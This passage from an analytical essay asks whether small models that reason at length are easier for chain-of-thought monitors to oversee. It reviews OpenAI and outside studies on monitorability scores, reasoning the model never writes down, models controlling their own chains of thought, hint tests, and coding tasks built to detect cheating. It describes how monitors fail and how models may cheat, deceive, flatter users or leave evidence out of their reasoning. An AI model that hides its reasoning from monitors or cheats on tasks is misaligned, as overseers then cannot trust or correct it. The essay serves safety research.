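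Ansari lists twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, and finds that major providers already run the basic technology for fifteen of them. A second reviewer rated seven of the twenty and gave five of them the same rating as Ansari. But the ratings cover commercial providers, and Ansari finds none of the controls adequate against a state-backed provider. Checking customers is also harder for inference than for training, because inference arrives as huge numbers of small requests, and inspecting them intrudes on users' privacy. Someone who runs a small open model on their own computer bypasses the provider, and a small model left to think for a long time is well suited to that.

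Rules could also apply to companies instead of models. Ord thinks the risk of secret progress inside laboratories strengthens the case for this, because a company's duties would cover models it never releases. SB 53 already does this in part through its revenue test. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that California's November 2026 recommendations for further legislation include ongoing oversight requirements for developers. Such rules work best where the danger comes from a few large developers, and do little about a person or small firm that downloads a model someone else trained and pays only for the model's thinking time.

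## Whether a small model's longer reasoning is easier to monitor

A small model that thinks for a long time leaves a long record of its reasoning, ten times as long as the large model's in the first section's example. A developer can have a second model, called a monitor, read this record for signs that the first one is cheating, lying or exceeding its instructions. If the longer record gives the monitor more evidence, the developer might prefer the small model even when it costs more to run.

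OpenAI defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict a chosen property of a model's behaviour. The property may be misconduct, such as deception, or something harmless, such as relying on a hint. A low score can mean the model left the evidence out of its reasoning or the monitor missed it. In almost every setting OpenAI tested, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers.

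### Steps that a model doesn't write down

A larger model does more computation for each token, so more of its reasoning can take place inside the network without appearing in the text. It should therefore be harder to monitor than a small model that reaches the same level of ability by reasoning longer. But OpenAI also suggests that a small model may use its chain of thought less effectively, which could make it the harder one to monitor. If its answers don't follow from what it wrote, the text won't help a monitor predict them.

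*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) measured both effects in 25 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each problem gave the positions of four letters in four boxes, followed by 2 to 24 swaps. In one test, the model had to give the final arrangement without writing any steps. In another, Xin gave the model the start of a solution containing one wrong arrangement and checked whether it continued from that arrangement. The table shows the results for the post-trained Qwen3 models.

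| Parameters | Correct after two swaps, with no written steps | Carried on from the wrong arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.7% | 17.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 23.3% | 85.4% |
| 4 billion | 46.3% | 91.3% |
| 8 billion | 44.7% | 94.1% |
| 14 billion | 58.3% | 99.6% |

The larger models beat the 4.2% expected from random guessing, so they could do a little of the work without writing it down. But with four or more swaps, even the 14-billion-parameter model did no better than chance unless it wrote out its steps.

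The last column probably makes the smallest models look harder to monitor than they are. To count as carrying on from the wrong arrangement, a model also had to make all the remaining swaps correctly. The 0.6-billion-parameter model usually failed this test because it made new mistakes (55% of runs) or gave no usable answer (24%). It went back to the true arrangement, which would suggest it had ignored the text, in only 3% of runs. For every model, the answer contradicted the last written step in at most 2% of runs. A monitor that read a muddled chain to the end could therefore usually have predicted the answer.

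When Xin counted only problems where the model had got the earlier steps right on its own, reliance on the text still rose with model size. That check doesn't remove mistakes made after the edit, so it only partly separates reliance from accuracy. The worry about small models seems most serious below about 4 billion parameters in the Qwen3 family, although an 8-billion-parameter Llama model continued from the wrong arrangement only 73% of the time. These results come from one artificial task, with Qwen3's thinking mode switched off, so they are weak evidence about the long chains of thought that reasoning models write.

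Two earlier results that Xin discusses suggest the opposite. Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models often depended less on their written reasoning, and on MonitorBench, a 2026 set of tests, more capable models tended to be less monitorable. Xin argues that the effect of size depends on whether the model needs written steps to solve the problem. If a large model can solve it without them, its answer may not depend on what it writes. A small model needs written steps for more problems, which helps with monitoring, provided it can use them properly.

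The amount of work models can do without writing out their reasoning may also be growing quickly. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes AISI's test of this on competition mathematics. Astra's time horizon at a 50% success rate was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. OpenAI has not published the size of either model, so the difference can't be attributed to size.

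### How the tests score a monitor

OpenAI built 13 evaluations to measure monitorability, using three kinds of test. Intervention tests change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and measure whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the answer. Process tests use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires a certain theorem, and the monitor must identify which steps the model took. In outcome-property tests, the monitor must predict behaviour that a program or grader can check, such as cheating on a coding task.

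The score is the share of positive cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.72. One that flags every case as cheating scores zero, because it clears no honest work, and one that decides by coin flip scores 0.25.

By this measure, most leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable in December 2025, and models that thought for longer were generally more so. There were exceptions, such as very low scores on Scruples, a test of whether a monitor can spot reasoning about pleasing the user.

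### Models of different sizes at equal ability

To study the effect of size directly, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute spanned two orders of magnitude, making the models deeper and wider as compute grew. If they followed the standard training recipe, the largest model had about ten times as many parameters as the smallest. OpenAI then trained each model with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks.

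It ran every model at a range of reasoning efforts and plotted monitorability against average success on GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025 and Codeforces. This made it possible to compare a small model at high effort with a larger one at low effort with about the same average success.

In general, a developer planning to use a model at low effort could replace it with a smaller one at higher effort, which would have comparable ability and be easier to monitor. The smaller model would use more inference compute, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". If the developer instead used the extra compute to let the original model think for longer, it would perform slightly better than the smaller model but be harder to monitor. OpenAI also uses the term for the small loss of ability from choosing the smaller model.

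The smaller model may have been easier to monitor because its reasoning was longer, because it did less unwritten computation per token, or both. At equal ability it wrote more, and longer reasoning tends to be easier to monitor in a model of any size. Only a comparison at equal length could separate the two causes, since the smaller model writes more tokens even when both use the same inference compute. If length matters most, a developer could get much of the benefit by having the large model write more.

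The evidence also has important gaps. OpenAI trained each model only once, so it can't tell how much the results vary between training runs. The medium-sized model's results didn't fit the pattern of the others, possibly by chance. OpenAI interpolated the points on its chart between the effort levels it measured. The ability tests covered the same kinds of task as the reinforcement learning, and a small model might fall further behind on other work, as gpt-oss-20b did on health conversations. The comparison ignores waiting time, which usually counts against long reasoning.

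### When each model faces different questions

Models of different sizes are difficult to compare using tests with hints. Suppose a model chooses option B 30% of the time without a hint and 60% of the time with one. About half of its B answers with the hint are due to the hint, but nobody can tell which ones. If the hint raised the rate only to 31%, about one B answer in 31 would be due to it, too few to judge a monitor by. Testers therefore keep only the questions on which the hint clearly changes the model's answers.

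In mid-2026, outside researchers ran these tests on three sizes of Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the average share of questions that passed the filter.

| Question set | Questions | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 90 | 20% | 19% | 24% |
| GPQA | 445 | 17% | 16% | 16% |
| MATH | 500 | 5% | 3% | 3% |

On MATH, the two larger models had only about 15 usable questions each. The filter also leaves each model with a different subset, even when it keeps a similar share of questions. A model confident of its answer will tend to ignore the hint, so a strong model's subset probably lacks some questions that a weak model's includes.

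*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found that models were less monitorable on harder questions, so a difference in difficulty between two subsets could create an apparent effect of model size or hide a real one. OpenAI's 2026 system card leaves out hint results when fewer than 10% of questions show a detectable effect. That rule would exclude all three MATH results in the table, but it wouldn't give the models the same questions.

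The outside researchers found a different problem in coding tasks that were supposed to be impossible without cheating. In each task, the model must write a far shorter or faster version of a working program that is assumed to be close to the best possible. If the model passes all the checks, the test records that it cheated, and the monitor loses credit unless it also flags the model for cheating.

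Some of the tasks turned out to be solvable. One set a limit of 96 characters for a program that originally had 1,317, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a valid version in 93. In the version that set a time limit and prohibited altering the checks, the model passed 14 of 125 attempts, each with a genuine solution. In the versions that limited length, counting only unjustified workarounds as cheating raised the monitorability score by about 17 points.

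Mistakes like these are likely to count against stronger models, because a stronger model will find more genuine solutions, which the monitor will correctly not flag as cheating. Comparing models at equal ability, as OpenAI did with its model family, should reduce this bias but may not remove it, since two models with the same average score on mathematics, science and programming contests can differ in how well they shorten a program.

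OpenAI found some mislabelled cases too. On a test of whether models get a user's consent before acting, its reviewers concluded that most of the monitor's misses were disagreements with the grader, not hidden reasoning. Labelling errors matter most when the true difference between two models is small. The hint tests are also limited as evidence about safety, because a model that openly mentions a hint may not reveal a harmful plan.

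### Training, length and monitorability

Ability is a poor guide to monitorability even within a single model. Xiong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with reinforcement learning on several kinds of task, and measured ability and monitorability during training. Ability rose in most runs, but its relationship with monitorability was weak and varied. As Qwen3's ability rose, its monitorability tended to fall on mathematics and rise on code. In the DeepSeek model, the two rose together on mathematics but often moved in opposite directions on other tasks.

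The choice of training tasks made a clearer difference. When Xiong and colleagues added tasks that reward following precise instructions, Qwen3's highest monitorability score rose from 0.54 to 0.63 and the DeepSeek model's rose from 0.42 to 0.50. Qwen3, the larger model, had the higher peak with every mixture of tasks for which they reported one. This fits the concern that very small models use their reasoning poorly, but the two models had different training histories and Xiong and colleagues did not match them for ability.

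Xiong and colleagues also found that training a model to reason at length can make it harder to monitor. When they raised the limit on the DeepSeek model's responses during training from 4,096 tokens to 8,192, its average monitorability fell from 0.36 to 0.29, although its ability improved slightly. They suggest that the higher limit encouraged rambling or repetitive reasoning. This result is compatible with OpenAI's finding about longer thinking, because OpenAI varied how long finished models thought, while Xiong and colleagues varied how long a model could write during training. But a small model has to learn to reason at length before it can replace a large one, and that training could reduce its advantage in monitorability. The experiment used only one very small model trained on mathematics, so the effect may not hold for others.

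Results for newer models support the view that length matters a great deal. OpenAI found that a monitor reading only the chain of thought did worse with GPT-6 Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter chains that often left out evidence the monitor needed, and the gap narrowed when the chains were longer. At medium effort, Astra's chains were much shorter than Sol's, so a developer who switched from Sol to Astra at that setting would have had less to read. On two tests, one about destructive actions and one about health questions, Astra was harder to monitor even when its chains were as long as Sol's.

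A monitor can also trust the reasoning more if the model has little control over how it reasons. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* measures this control by asking models to follow simple rules in their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. In two families of open models, larger models followed the rules somewhat more often, though the effect levelled off at larger sizes. Longer reasoning made models follow the rules less often. Both findings suggest that a small model that thinks at length has less control over its reasoning than a larger one that thinks briefly.

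When OpenAI published those results in March 2026, no leading model it tested followed the rules more than 15.4% of the time. By September, OpenAI reported that Astra followed them in 60.9% of chains between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 23.2% for GPT-6 Sol, a less capable model of the same generation. AISI found that Astra's control also fell considerably over longer stretches of reasoning, so length still helps monitoring, but the low scores of early 2026 can no longer be assumed to hold for the strongest models.

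### The price of a readable model

The monitorability tax covers the computation needed to run a small model at length, but not the computation needed to train it to reason that way. Karthik, Liza and colleagues argue that this training could take far more computation than training a larger model of equal ability, because ability grows more slowly with reinforcement learning than with pretraining. They suggest that some steps take less computation inside the network. Writing out the recall of a fact, for example, takes many more tokens and adds little accuracy. Developers also often limit the length of answers during reinforcement learning, which pushes models to write less.

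Karthik and colleagues argue this without measurements. In the first section's example, the small model took a tenth as much computation to train as the large one, so it would need extra reinforcement learning equal to nine times its original training before the totals matched. That could happen if the gap in ability were wide enough, but it would be a very large amount of extra training. Distilling a larger model's reasoning into the small one might take less computation, although the developer would then need the larger model as well.

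Karthik and colleagues propose changing how a model computes instead of making it smaller. Their version of a 1.5-billion-parameter model can stop at an intermediate layer when the next token is easy to predict, which leaves less spare computation for unwritten reasoning. On 50 grade-school mathematics problems, it stopped early on 47% of tokens at their preferred setting, but skipped only 6.4% of layers on average because most stops came late in the network. A more aggressive setting skipped 22.4% but made the reasoning almost incoherent. These early results show that the mechanism works, but Karthik and colleagues had not yet tested whether it makes a model easier to monitor.

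Reading the reasoning also takes compute. If the monitor has 80 billion parameters, reading the small model's 20,000 tokens takes about 3.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP by the simple rule, ten times what the small model used to write them. Reading the large model's 2,000 tokens takes a tenth as much. A smaller monitor would use less compute, but OpenAI found that larger and more capable models generally make better monitors. A developer who checks every answer could therefore use more compute on the monitor than on the model being monitored.

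Follow-up questions may provide some of the same benefit with less compute. After a model answered, OpenAI asked it a question, such as whether it had used a hint in a meaningful way, and gave the monitor both the old and new reasoning. On average across four of OpenAI's reasoning models, this improved monitorability, especially at low effort, and repeating the question improved it further. The monitor gained less when it saw only the model's reply to the question, so most of the useful information was in the new reasoning. A developer could use a large model at low effort and ask follow-up questions only in cases that deserve a closer look, although OpenAI describes these results as preliminary.
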